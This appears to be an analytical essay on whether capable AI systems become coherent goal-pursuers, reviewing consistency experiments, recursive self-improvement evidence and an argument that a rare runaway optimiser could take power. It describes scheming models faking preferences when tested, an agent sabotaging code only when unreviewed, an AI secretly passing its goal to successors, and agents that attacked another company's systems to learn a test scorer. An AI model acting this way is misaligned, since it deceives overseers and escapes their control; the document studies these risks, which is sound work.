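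He also gives a reason why a schemer might turn into a fitness-seeker. A schemer has to remember that it wants reward only as a means to paperclips, and that it should stop pursuing reward if it finds a better way to get them. If no better way appears during training, the AI never uses this part of its reasoning, which may gradually disappear. The AI would then want reward or influence for its own sake.

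### When an agent reflects on its drives

An AI's motives may keep changing after training if it remembers its past work and thinks about its own behaviour. Suppose an office assistant has one drive to answer every message quickly and another to check every fact, and it notices that it keeps sending answers and then correcting them. It might adopt a rule about which messages need checking, which would leave both drives in place. Or it might decide that both drives serve a larger aim, such as making the company succeed, and that aim could give it opinions about matters that neither drive touched.

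Mallen has since written that his model leaves out reflection, which might be the main source of an AI's motives. He compares reflection to human culture, which explains much of what people want that evolution doesn't explain. AIs that share a memory could pass ideas to one another in a similar way. He thinks this doesn't have much effect yet because errors tend to accumulate in today's systems, making them too unstable over long periods.

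He expects fitness-seeking to be fragile when an AI reflects on what it wants. "Reward on this episode" has no obvious meaning for an AI that controls its own training or is deciding what to do with other planets. An AI that wants reward now also has little reason to make sure it will want the same thing next year, whereas an AI with a long-term goal has a strong reason to preserve that goal. In an AI with many short-term drives and one weak long-term goal, the long-term goal could therefore grow stronger each time the AI reconsiders what it wants.

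This is one of the better arguments that a mixture of drives might give way to a single goal, but Mallen isn't sure it's right. When an agent changes its values, the change has immediate effects as well as distant ones, so short-term drives can also influence the outcome. An agent with a firm rule against becoming something its developers wouldn't approve of might refuse to let the long-term goal take over, even if the rule had never been part of any plan.

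## Whether more capable systems pursue goals more consistently

If varied training or reflection turns a mixture of drives into a single goal, AI systems should become more consistent as they become more capable. The five views lead to different expectations:

- If advanced AI will maximise expected utility, one scoring of outcomes should predict a system's choices better and better, whatever the setting.
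- A planner with one objective should fail less often, and the failures that remain should increasingly share a cause, like the fitness coach's confusion of tracker counts with fitness.
- Services should become more reliable at their own tasks, but no preference should carry over from one task to the next.
- A better predictor should play its character more faithfully. It should be about as consistent as the character is, and change when the character changes.
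- An agent with context-dependent drives should become more consistent within each kind of situation, but not across them unless, as in Mallen's behavioural selection model, varied training favours a general motive.

Several teams have measured the consistency of language models since 2025. Their results seem to conflict, mostly because they measured different things.

### Repeated mistakes and scattered mistakes

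A model can fail because it does the same wrong thing every time, or because it does something different every time. In January 2026, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated these two kinds of failure with a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, added up over all the questions:

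error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error

A value of 0 means the model repeats the same mistakes, and a value of 1 means its mistakes have no consistent direction.

Suppose a coding agent repairs the same program 40 times, and 25 automatic tests check each repair. Nine tests pass every time, and the other 16 each fail in 10 of the 40 attempts. A failed test counts as an error of 1, so the average error is 16/25 × 0.25 = 0.16. On each unreliable test, the average result falls 0.25 short of a pass, which gives a bias² of 16/25 × 0.25² = 0.04. The remaining 0.12 is variance, so the error-incoherence, which is the share of the error due to variance, is 0.12 / 0.16 = 0.75. An agent that failed the same four tests in every attempt would also have an error of 0.16, but all of it would be bias, so its error-incoherence would be 0.

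Statisticians usually estimate bias and variance by training a model many times. Hägele and colleagues instead kept each model fixed and ran it at least 30 times on each question, with different random seeds. For the knowledge and science questions, they also varied the worked examples in the prompt. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 models on four sets of tasks:

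- **GPQA** consists of difficult multiple-choice questions in science.
- **MMLU** consists of multiple-choice questions on general knowledge.
- **SWE-bench** asks an agent to fix real software faults, and automatic tests check the result.
- **The safety questions** ask, for example, whether a model would accept changes to its training or being disconnected.

On GPQA and MMLU, the three commercial models gave a probability for each possible answer. The researchers therefore used a version of the formula that applies to probabilities:

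average error = D(y, f̄) + average of D(f̄, f)

Here y is the right answer, f is the set of probabilities from one attempt, f̄ is the average of f over attempts, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term corresponds to bias² and the second to variance. Other versions of the formula gave similar results.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

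Error-incoherence rose as the model reasoned for longer or took more actions, in every set of tasks. In an extreme case, which the researchers chose for its high variance, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected.

Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty might explain the pattern. To check this, Hägele and colleagues compared longer-than-median attempts at each question with shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but had much higher error-incoherence. They found the same on SWE-bench when they split attempts by the number of actions.

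A critic suggested that this might reflect the questions rather than the models, since a short argument may support only one or two of the possible answers, while a long one can lead to any of them. Another reader thought the result was trivial because harder tasks cause more random mistakes. But more mistakes don't automatically mean a larger share of variance. If a test fails in a fraction q of attempts, its error is q and its bias² is q², so its error-incoherence is 1 − q, which falls as failures become more frequent. The rise with length on SWE-bench is therefore a real finding, although its cause is uncertain.

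By contrast, giving models a larger reasoning budget improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. The researchers think the larger budget may help models notice and correct their mistakes.

The effect of model size on error incoherence depended on task difficulty. Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU, grouping the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group. Their error incoherence fell on the easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the rise was noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate in all groups, while variance fell much more slowly on the hard questions. Gemma 3 models followed the same pattern on MMLU, but Llama 3 models showed no rise on the hardest group.

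AI agents can complete longer tasks while their error-incoherence rises, because error-incoherence measures only the share of their remaining error that comes from variance. If a model's bias² falls from 0.10 to 0.01 and its variance from 0.10 to 0.04, its total error falls by three quarters while its error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

These experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, so the effects may be larger or smaller in newer ones.

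### A network that imitates an optimiser

Hägele and colleagues also wanted to know whether a network learns what to aim for before it learns to get there reliably. They trained small networks to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a four-dimensional valley:

f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b)

The lowest point is b, and the matrix A determines how steep the valley is in each direction. The program always takes a small downhill step of fixed length. The researchers recorded 20,000 descents from different starting points and trained networks with 47,000 to 5 million parameters to predict each step, digit by digit. Each network then took 2,048 steps of its own, each starting where the previous one ended.

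The larger networks followed the correct path for longer and finished closer to the bottom. Their bias fell much faster than their variance, so variance made up a growing share of the error. The researchers concluded that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it over many steps.

RobertM (2026) objects in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the small networks' bias came from a lack of ability. A network that gets stuck halfway down the valley has a large bias, but it isn't aiming for the halfway point. Another reader thought the experiment was still some evidence that networks learn the right target first.

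This result was likely, however, because every example the networks were trained on led to the same lowest point. The agent that learns to reach red doors is a harder case, since reaching doors and reaching red things fit its training equally well. An experiment in which two objectives each fit all the examples would give better evidence of whether capable systems acquire the right goal.

### Averaging several attempts

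Combining several answers reduces variance. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while the bias stayed the same. If a question had a bias² of 0.04 and a variance of 0.12, averaging four answers would reduce the variance to 0.03, giving a total error of 0.07 and an error-incoherence of 0.43.

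An agent acting in the world often can't use this method. For example, it can't send an email four times and average the results, but it could write four drafts and compare them before sending one. Developers can therefore make a system more consistent without making the underlying network more consistent. This matters for forecasts because people will use the whole system.

### Inconsistent errors and inconsistent goals

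Hägele and colleagues concluded that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal. A blog post about their paper describes a hypothetical AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, causing a meltdown.

RobertM argues that the measurements don't support this conclusion, because inconsistent errors on a task don't have to come from inconsistent goals. Error-incoherence also ignores the number of errors. A model with very small variance and even smaller bias scores close to 1, even though it almost always achieves its aim. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question scores 0.

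A system with a fixed goal can even produce scattered errors on purpose. The best strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to choose at random, so a perfect player's moves vary from game to game. Or suppose an agent wants to sabotage a company's software and does so in 1 of every 100 attempts at a task, when it notices that nobody will review its code. If a test catches the sabotage, the code fails that test in 1% of attempts and the test's error-incoherence is 0.99, even though the agent may have had the same goal in all 100 attempts.

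One of the paper's researchers replied that a deceptive AI would show up as bias, because it would consistently cause an outcome people don't want. That is true if the tasks give the AI opportunities to cause that outcome and it always takes them. But a careful schemer would take few of them, or wait until the tests were over.

The researchers accepted that their original term, "incoherence", had caused confusion. One of them said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more exact name for what they had measured, and that they hadn't studied whether the errors within a single attempt point in the same direction. Consistency within an attempt matters more to the danger of a runaway optimiser. An agent that chose a different goal each morning and pursued it relentlessly until evening could do great harm in a single day, even though it would look very inconsistent across days.

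The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect inconsistency. Almost none of the processes a network could follow minimise a fixed objective, so developers have to work hard to get one that does. RobertM quotes Claude Opus 4.5's reply that almost none of these processes produce grammatical English either, yet training reliably finds networks that do. The researcher agreed, and said the point was that every useful property takes work. He added that companies are trying to reduce the total error, without particularly trying to control how it divides into bias and variance.

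Another reader gave a better defence of the paper. Some arguments about dangerous AI assume that a system's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its intended goal does. Such a system would be able to achieve its wrong goal and should usually fail in the same way each time, so scattered failures are evidence against that assumption. The reader considered this evidence extremely weak for much more capable AI. That seems fair, since the models in the experiments had little opportunity to pursue goals of their own.

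Hägele and colleagues also report an older survey in which one group of people ranked 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by how well a single set of goals explains their behaviour. The more intelligent entities tended to rank as less coherent. A commenter on RobertM's essay thought this was probably right in one sense, since Google's activities fit together less well now than when it had ten employees, although it can do far more. People may also be less unified than worms, but they are much more dangerous to other species. A system can therefore carry out a particular project very effectively without having one purpose behind everything it does.

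The paper includes an important exception to its conclusion. If developers train a model on a badly chosen objective, the resulting bias could dominate as the model's other errors disappear. The July 2026 attack on the company Hugging Face by OpenAI agents suggests how this might look. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the agents for the evaluation group METR, and noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that their motive was to understand how their test's scorer worked. This looks more like consistent pursuit of a score than distraction, as one would expect from a fitness-seeker.

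### Preferences that fit a utility function

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that language models become more consistent as they grow. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 23 models which of two described states they would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They repeated the questions with the options in both orders and recorded how often each model chose each option.

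A model's answers sometimes varied, so the researchers gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference into a probability. Suppose the parrot has an average utility of 1.0, the property law has 0.4, and both have a variance of 0.5. The difference is 0.6 and the square root is 1, so the model should choose the parrot 73% of the time. If utilities like these predict choices that the researchers held back, one scale summarises the model's preferences well.

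The fit improved with model size. Larger models were also more decisive and had fewer cyclic preferences. For the largest models, the chance that three outcomes formed a cycle was below 1%, compared with 25% for a model that answered by tossing a coin, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles. The researchers could also predict a model's utilities from its internal activations, and their predictions were more accurate for larger models.

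Other tests examined whether the models treat their preferences as a utility maximiser would:

- **Gambles:** the utility of a lottery, such as a 50% chance of 100 dollars, was closer to the average utility of its outcomes in larger models. This was also true when the model had to estimate the probabilities itself, for example for an election.
- **Means to ends:** larger models increasingly valued a situation according to how likely it was to lead to a good result. The effect disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic.
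- **Open questions:** the researchers asked questions such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60% of the time.

These findings are the best direct evidence for the expected-utility view, but most concern models' stated preferences. A model can rank 500 outcomes consistently without acting to bring about the one it ranks highest. Even on the open questions, up to 40% of the largest models' answers differed from their highest-utility option.

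The method also can't detect gaps in a model's preferences. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but when a model must answer "A" or "B", its answer can't express a gap like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. If the model chooses each option half the time, it might be indifferent or have a preferential gap. Slightly improving one of the options, as Thornley does with the extra dollar, would help distinguish the two.

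Some of the results suggest inconsistency. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives, but the researchers note that it may deny preferring one country's people when asked directly. Its preferences may therefore depend on how the question is asked.

In another test, models chose between 1,000 dollars immediately and a different sum up to 60 months later. GPT-4o's choices closely followed a hyperbolic curve, where a later sum is worth

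amount / (1 + k × delay)

This curve fitted the choices better as models grew. The researchers emphasise that it gives considerable weight to the distant future, but it can also make an agent abandon its plans. Suppose k is 0.2 per month and the agent can have 1,000 dollars now or 1,150 in a month. The later sum is worth 1,150 / 1.2 = 958, so the agent takes the money now. If the same choice is still a year away, the two sums are worth 1,000 / 3.4 = 294 and 1,150 / 3.6 = 319, so the agent plans to wait. When the year is over, it changes its mind, as people often do. In this respect the larger models resemble people more than they resemble an ideal utility maximiser, as someone who thinks of them as predictors of human text would expect.

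The utilities of different models also became more similar as the models grew, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because their pretraining data overlaps. If so, a larger model may give consistent answers because it has learned a common human ranking of outcomes, or because it plays one character more consistently. Neither explanation requires the model to be a maximiser. The researchers did find that larger models were less willing to accept large changes to their preferences, as instrumental convergence would predict, but they say this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes.

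The results from Mazeika and colleagues and from Hägele and colleagues conflict less than they seem to, because the tasks differed in difficulty. Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between two short descriptions, which takes little reasoning, and Hägele and colleagues also found that larger models were more consistent on easy questions. Their contrary result came from the hardest questions, where models reason for longest and have the most chances to go off course.

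### Whether models use their abilities

A model may have consistent preferences and still make little effort to satisfy them. Everitt and colleagues measured this effort separately, by comparing what a model achieves with what its abilities would allow. In their block-building task, a model that always stops measuring too early could make exactly the same mistake in every attempt. It would then have an error-incoherence of 0 but still be only partly goal-directed.

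For a similar reason, Arghal and colleagues first tested their model's basic abilities, since a model that always fails at a task may lack the ability rather than the goal. The model's behaviour was robust to changes in the grid worlds that kept the difficulty the same, but it was sensitive to difficulty. A harder test can therefore make a model look less goal-directed. To find out whether goal-directedness rises with capability, researchers would need to repeat such tests on successive models and adjust the difficulty to each model's abilities.

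### Drifting from several aims to one

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether language models could keep several aims in balance over a long period. They used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models, and ran each of them 10 times for 100 steps in four simple text games:

- In one game, the model harvests a resource that grows back faster when more of it is left.
- In another, it keeps a quantity close to a target, as a body does with its temperature.
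- A harder version has two such quantities, each with its own target.
- In the last game, the model divides up to 10 units per step between two stores. Each additional unit in a store is worth less than the one before, and an imbalance between the stores costs points.

The models received the full history of the game and a separate score for each aim, but no combined score, so they had to balance the aims themselves.

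Maximising one number is a bad strategy in these games. In the game with one target, the quantity changes at random by between −5 and +3 each step. It falls by 1 on average, so the model should usually add about 1. The model earns a point for each unit it adds, but if the quantity is more than 10 away from its target, the model loses 10 points for every unit of distance. If the target is 100 and the quantity is 105, adding 10 earns 10 points but brings the quantity to about 115, so the model loses about 150 points.

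Some runs went well throughout. In many others, the models behaved sensibly for tens of steps, then began to neglect one of the aims or to increase a quantity without limit, sometimes by larger and larger amounts. They could wait when the game had one target but had trouble waiting when it had two. In the harvesting game, GPT-4o mini let the resource grow to its maximum and then took too little of it, often in a repetitive pattern.

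Pihlakas and Kuriakose say that these failures systematically resemble runaway optimisers. They also allow that the unlimited growth could be self-imitation, with the model continuing the pattern of its earlier actions. A text predictor whose context shows additions of 2, 4, 6 and 8 units may add 10 next, regardless of the effect on the score. The games don't require memory of earlier steps, so researchers could test this explanation by hiding those steps from the model. If it stopped escalating, it was probably copying itself, whereas continued escalation would look more like the pursuit of a goal.

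The researchers found many of these patterns by reading the logs, and they tested only two models, both now old. The experiments therefore show that such drift can happen, but not how common it is in current agents. They also show that error-incoherence can miss consistent behaviour within a run. The runs went wrong at different times and sometimes on different aims, so much of the error across runs could count as variance, even though a model could keep increasing one number for dozens of steps in a single run.

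### An experiment that would separate the views

In all of these experiments, researchers chose the task or wrote the options, and judged the model against a goal or scale they had chosen. None of the experiments tests whether a preference found with a questionnaire also guides the model's behaviour across several kinds of long task. The evidence so far suggests that larger models are more consistent in short, familiar choices, but that in long tasks models still make scattered errors and also drift into pursuing a single goal. This fits predictors and agents with many drives somewhat better than it fits a maximiser with one fixed scoring of outcomes. But the evidence comes mostly from models with a lot of pretraining, so it is weak evidence about the systems that Byrnes expects.

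A better experiment would use a trade-off that appears in many kinds of work, such as cost against pollution. Researchers could take a series of models from one developer, including versions with different amounts of reinforcement learning, and do the following with each:

1. Ask the model to choose between short descriptions of cheaper and cleaner outcomes, and fit a utility function to its answers.
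2. Put the same trade-off into long simulated tasks, such as buying factory supplies, programming a delivery system and advising a city council.
3. Check that the model notices the trade-off in each task and is able to carry out either option.
4. Run each task at least 30 times from the same starting point, and use the choices in one task to predict those in the others.
5. Repeat the tasks with a scorer that rewards something the user didn't ask for, and again with instructions that give the model a different character.

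Suppose a utility function fitted to the purchasing task predicts 90% of the model's later purchases. If it predicts choices in the other tasks almost as well, and the predictions improve in more capable models, the expected-utility view gains support. If it predicts only 55% of choices in the other tasks, but a separate utility function fitted to each task predicts well, the model probably has context-dependent drives. If the model's choices change with the scorer, even against the user's request, it is behaving like a reinforcement learner with one objective, and if they change with its character, it is behaving like a predictor. If it does whatever each user asks and shows no preference when the instructions leave the choice open, it is behaving like one of Drexler's services.

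The main difficulty is that a capable model may recognise that it is being tested. A schemer could then show whatever preferences its developers hoped to find, and so look very consistent. Researchers would have to make the tasks hard to distinguish from ordinary work, or compare the results with the model's behaviour in real use.

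## Whether a rare runaway optimiser could matter more than the typical system

The experiments on consistency tested fairly typical language models. In a 2023 essay, the pseudonymous writer silentbob argued that typical systems may matter much less than a rare runaway optimiser, which would keep gaining capability and resources while other systems stayed as their developers had made them. If so, a forecaster could correctly predict what 99% of AI systems will be like and still be badly wrong about what happens.

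### The argument in six steps

silentbob imagines a "mind space" that contains every possible kind of mind. One part of it holds what he calls capable optimisers. A capable optimiser is much better than people at many things, such as planning, prediction and deception. It also knows, on some level, what its goal is, and actively works towards it. His argument runs as follows:

1. Capable optimisers can exist. Human minds are slow, biased and forgetful, so it would be surprising if nothing could be much more capable.
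2. People will be able to build one, whether by enlarging current systems, by a breakthrough or by connecting existing systems in new ways.
3. Nobody can reliably predict whether a new AI will be one. Developers know that training will reduce a network's errors on the training data, but not how the network will behave in unfamiliar conditions.
4. The most advanced AIs will probably be capable optimisers, because these systems can work on their own capability.
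5. Capable optimisers have an incentive to take power away from people, because of instrumental convergence.
6. People therefore need a capable optimiser with acceptable goals before anyone creates one with harmful goals.

The fourth step allows a rare kind of system to decide the outcome. silentbob imagines 100 AIs, of which 99 do what their developers built them to do. The last one has both the goal and the ability to improve itself and gather resources, so it will probably end up the most capable of the 100. He compares this to evolution, in which very few species learned to extend their abilities with tools and general intelligence, but one that did now outcompetes practically all other animals.

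The sixth step is less firm than it sounds. silentbob also considers rules and incentives that stop everyone from building a capable optimiser, or a powerful guardian that is not itself an optimiser. He thinks all of these would be very hard to achieve.

### How rare such a system could be

Suppose that each of 1,000 independent systems has a 0.1% chance of being a capable optimiser. The chance that at least one of them is would be

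1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

But copies of the same model aren't independent, because they share whatever tendencies training gave them. And a few companies train most of the leading models, using similar methods. If there are in effect only 10 independent systems, the chance falls to 1 − 0.999^10, or about 1%.

This is less reassuring than it looks, because many of the systems may be copies of the same model. If the 1,000 systems are 10 models with 100 copies each, the expected number of capable optimisers is still one. Usually there would be none, but in about one case in a hundred there would be at least 100, and the copies might share a goal and cooperate.

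silentbob infers that the share of capable optimisers mainly affects when the first one arrives, since developers keep building new systems. Suppose they produce 10 independent models a year. If each has a 1% chance of being a capable optimiser, the total chance passes 50% after 69 models, or about 7 years. If each has a 0.1% chance, it takes 693 models, or about 69 years. He acknowledges that a delay would give people more time to make AI safe. Sixty-two extra years would be an enormous help, so rarity matters more than his essay implies. The calculation also assumes that the chance per model stays the same, and it could rise as models become more capable.

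### How quickly it could overtake the others

Suppose that 100 systems each start with 1% of the total capability, and one of them improves itself. The result depends heavily on how long its improvements continue and on what the other 99 do:

| The self-improving system | The other 99 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps doubling | Stay the same | It passes all 99 combined after about 6.6 doublings |
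| Keeps doubling | Double half as often | It passes them after about 13.3 doublings |
| Keeps doubling | Double equally often | It never passes them |
| Gains 100%, then 50%, then 25%, and so on | Stay the same | It stalls at about 4.8 times its starting capability |

The argument therefore assumes that self-improvement brings lasting returns, that rivals and defenders fail to keep pace, and that developers can reach such a system from where AI is now. Companies replace their models every few months, so ordinary systems become more capable even without a goal of improving themselves. The argument's fourth step would look almost obvious if those systems were static, but a rogue system would have to improve faster than companies that have data centres, thousands of employees and AI systems of their own.

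### The objections silentbob considers

silentbob disagrees with critics who say that today's AI isn't really intelligent, but adds that the question hardly matters as long as people can eventually build capable optimisers. He also considers the possibilities that people will never manage to build optimisers, or that very capable systems reliably adopt good goals, but finds neither convincing.

A sufficiently capable AI might also tamper with its own reward and lose interest in the world. silentbob replies that practically every capable optimiser would have to do this, because a single exception would be enough for his argument. Even an AI that did so could resist anyone who tried to undo the change.

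Evolution has apparently never produced a capable optimiser, which might seem to count against him. He answers that this could be survivorship bias, because if it had, people might not be here to notice. His comparison with humans raises a different problem. He says in a footnote that most people aren't really optimisers, because their goals are vague and keep changing, so humans came to dominate other animals without being the kind of system he is worried about. They also did it together, over thousands of generations, by passing on what they learned. The comparison supports the idea that a rare ability to improve can decide an outcome, but it doesn't show that the winner needs one fixed goal or will be a single system. An agent with many context-dependent drives could fit the comparison just as well, and so could a company that uses AI to build better AI.

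The two objections he takes most seriously are that improving intelligence may be so hard that the process slows to a stop, and that people may never build an AI that can improve itself. He had little evidence about either in 2023, but there is some now because AI companies use their models to develop new ones.

### Whether each improvement leads to another

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate how strong this feedback would have to be. Better models help researchers find better algorithms, which lead to better models. At the same time, the remaining improvements may become harder to find. The economists ask whether progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. In their model, it would if

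r × g × c > 1

Here r compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1. The other two quantities use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which summarises a model's results on many benchmarks in one number. A model gains c points on this index when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient, and c is about 6.5 based on the data. The last quantity, g, is the proportional increase in research effort from a model that scores one point higher. The condition therefore holds if g is more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

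To estimate g, Cunningham and colleagues looked at the 16 points of progress between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers had reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Even if this was accurate and the earlier model hadn't helped at all, productivity grew by a factor of only 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09 per point, or 9%. At 15% per point, it would have risen more than ninefold. The economists conclude that the feedback wasn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, but they call the calculation very rough and think g is rising.

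Anthropic has been tracking a different threshold, the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026 the company said it didn't believe its models had reached this point, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI). The evaluation group METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

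METR's main finding was that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

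On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus that it had met its threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company as basing this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it has observed from current ones. According to documentation dated 9 November, its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has probably not met the threshold.

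Outsiders can't check much of this. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR also warned that the earlier rate may have been unusually slow (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to know by how much (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

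Other figures from the companies measure how much they use AI, which is a weaker guide to how much faster they progress. Anthropic, for example, says Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI R&D work (Campbell, 2026). Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily AI spending rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about 600 dollars in late August. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally. For example, The Decoder reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

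The METR report is good evidence that AI now speeds up AI research considerably, at least at one company, but it doesn't show that the acceleration would sustain itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) explains the difference with a reproduction number, much like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. Suppose an improvement worth 10 points helps researchers find another worth 5, which leads to one worth 2.5, and so on. The reproduction number is 0.5, and the gains shrink toward zero, adding up to 20 points in total. If the number is 1.2, the gains keep growing, from 10 to 12 to 14.4 and so on. Progress can be rapid even when the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration.

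### Where the gains might stop

Much of the current benefit from AI agents may come from easy improvements. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to an apple-picking robot that can reach only the lower branches. METR tested a similar idea using a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which people had made training 33 times as fast through 82 improvements. METR gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and budgets of up to $10,000, but they made only small further improvements, according to The Decoder. Newer models may do better.

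AI may also be able to improve only some parts of the process. Suppose training a model involves two necessary steps that use equal computing power, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI eliminated that step's computing needs, training would become only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues also describe possible shortages of data, computing power for experiments, and human judgement about which ideas to try.

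They think AI is more likely to accelerate first in areas where a program can easily check the results, such as coding and mathematics. An AI that became superhuman at optimising training code might still be mediocre at negotiating, running a business or evading the police. It wouldn't yet be a capable optimiser in silentbob's sense, although it might discover a learning method that made it one.

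None of these limits is certain to hold. In a July 2026 note for METR, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill wrote that the evidence for them wasn't overwhelming and that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. METR's later investigation found no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though METR had little confidence in this finding. Lasting returns are therefore a serious possibility. But silentbob's system has to become about 100 times as capable, and doubling the pace of research for a year is weak evidence that any system can do that before its gains run out.

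### Whether rivals and defenders keep pace

The companies' public models have stayed close together. In March 2026, the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of one another in a ranking based on human votes (Stanford HAI, 2026), so people would prefer the first model's answer to the fourth's only about 53% of the time. The lead also keeps changing. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on another index.

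However, public rankings leave out the models that companies keep to themselves, and METR found that Anthropic had three internal models better than any it had released. A short lead would also matter more if progress accelerated. A three-month lead makes a company's models about 19% more capable than its rival's if capability doubles every year, but eight times as capable if it doubles every month. Cunningham and colleagues warn that faster progress could thus turn small differences in skill between companies into large differences in power.

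The bigger difficulty for silentbob's argument is that the developer benefits from the improvements. At Anthropic, people direct the work and AI mostly assists them, and the gains go into the company's next model whether or not the current model seeks more capability. The evidence for lasting returns is therefore also evidence that systems can become more capable quickly without seeking to. An escaped copy of an AI would have to compete against its developer, which would still have the data centres, the staff and many other copies of the model.

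Defenders could also use ordinary AI systems to look for stolen computing power, repair software and inspect new models, as Drexler proposed. They don't have to match a runaway optimiser at everything. If it needs 10,000 chips for its next improvement, they may only have to notice that someone is using those chips. But defenders have to act in time, and an AI that is better at deception than they are may delay them.

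A capable optimiser might avoid this competition by staying inside the company that built it. Suppose an AI with a lasting goal of its own does much of the research for its successor and can secretly give it the same goal. The company then supplies the chips, money and protection, and each new model is more capable than the last. The AI doesn't have to outgrow its rivals from a 1% share, because its developer already has one of the largest shares in the world. This version of the argument holds even if ordinary systems improve too. But the AI would have to deceive its developer over several generations of models, and the developer would have many opportunities to discover the deception.

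This possibility depends on how much AI research the models do without close supervision. Fully autonomous work wasn't yet the main way AI contributed at Anthropic, but METR saw some signs that it would soon play a larger role. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that systems able to build their own successors might increase the risk of people losing control.

### Whether developers could reach such a system from here

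silentbob's third premise, that developers could end up with a capable optimiser, needs a path from current training methods to a system with both great ability and a lasting goal. Current models already supply some of the ability. They are also becoming easier to turn into agents. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face pursued a test score into another company's computers, but they could have done this without a lasting goal and without improving themselves.

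Each route could produce the missing goal in a different way. Byrnes's planner would have one from the start, and he has argued that it would be ruthless. A language model might acquire one through varied reinforcement learning or through reflection on its many drives. A collection of services might get one because its owner asks it to increase profits forever. None of these paths is certain, but silentbob's argument requires only one of them to work. Someone who is confident that no such system will arise has to be confident that every path will fail, including those that use methods nobody has invented yet.

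### From the likeliest route to the one that deserves attention

A forecaster asking which route is most likely can ignore a system with a 1% chance of appearing, but someone deciding what to guard against can't if that system could do more harm than all the others. Suppose the typical system has a 95% chance of causing one unit of harm and the rare one has a 1% chance of causing 1,000 units. The expected harm is 0.95 units from the typical system and 10 from the rare one.

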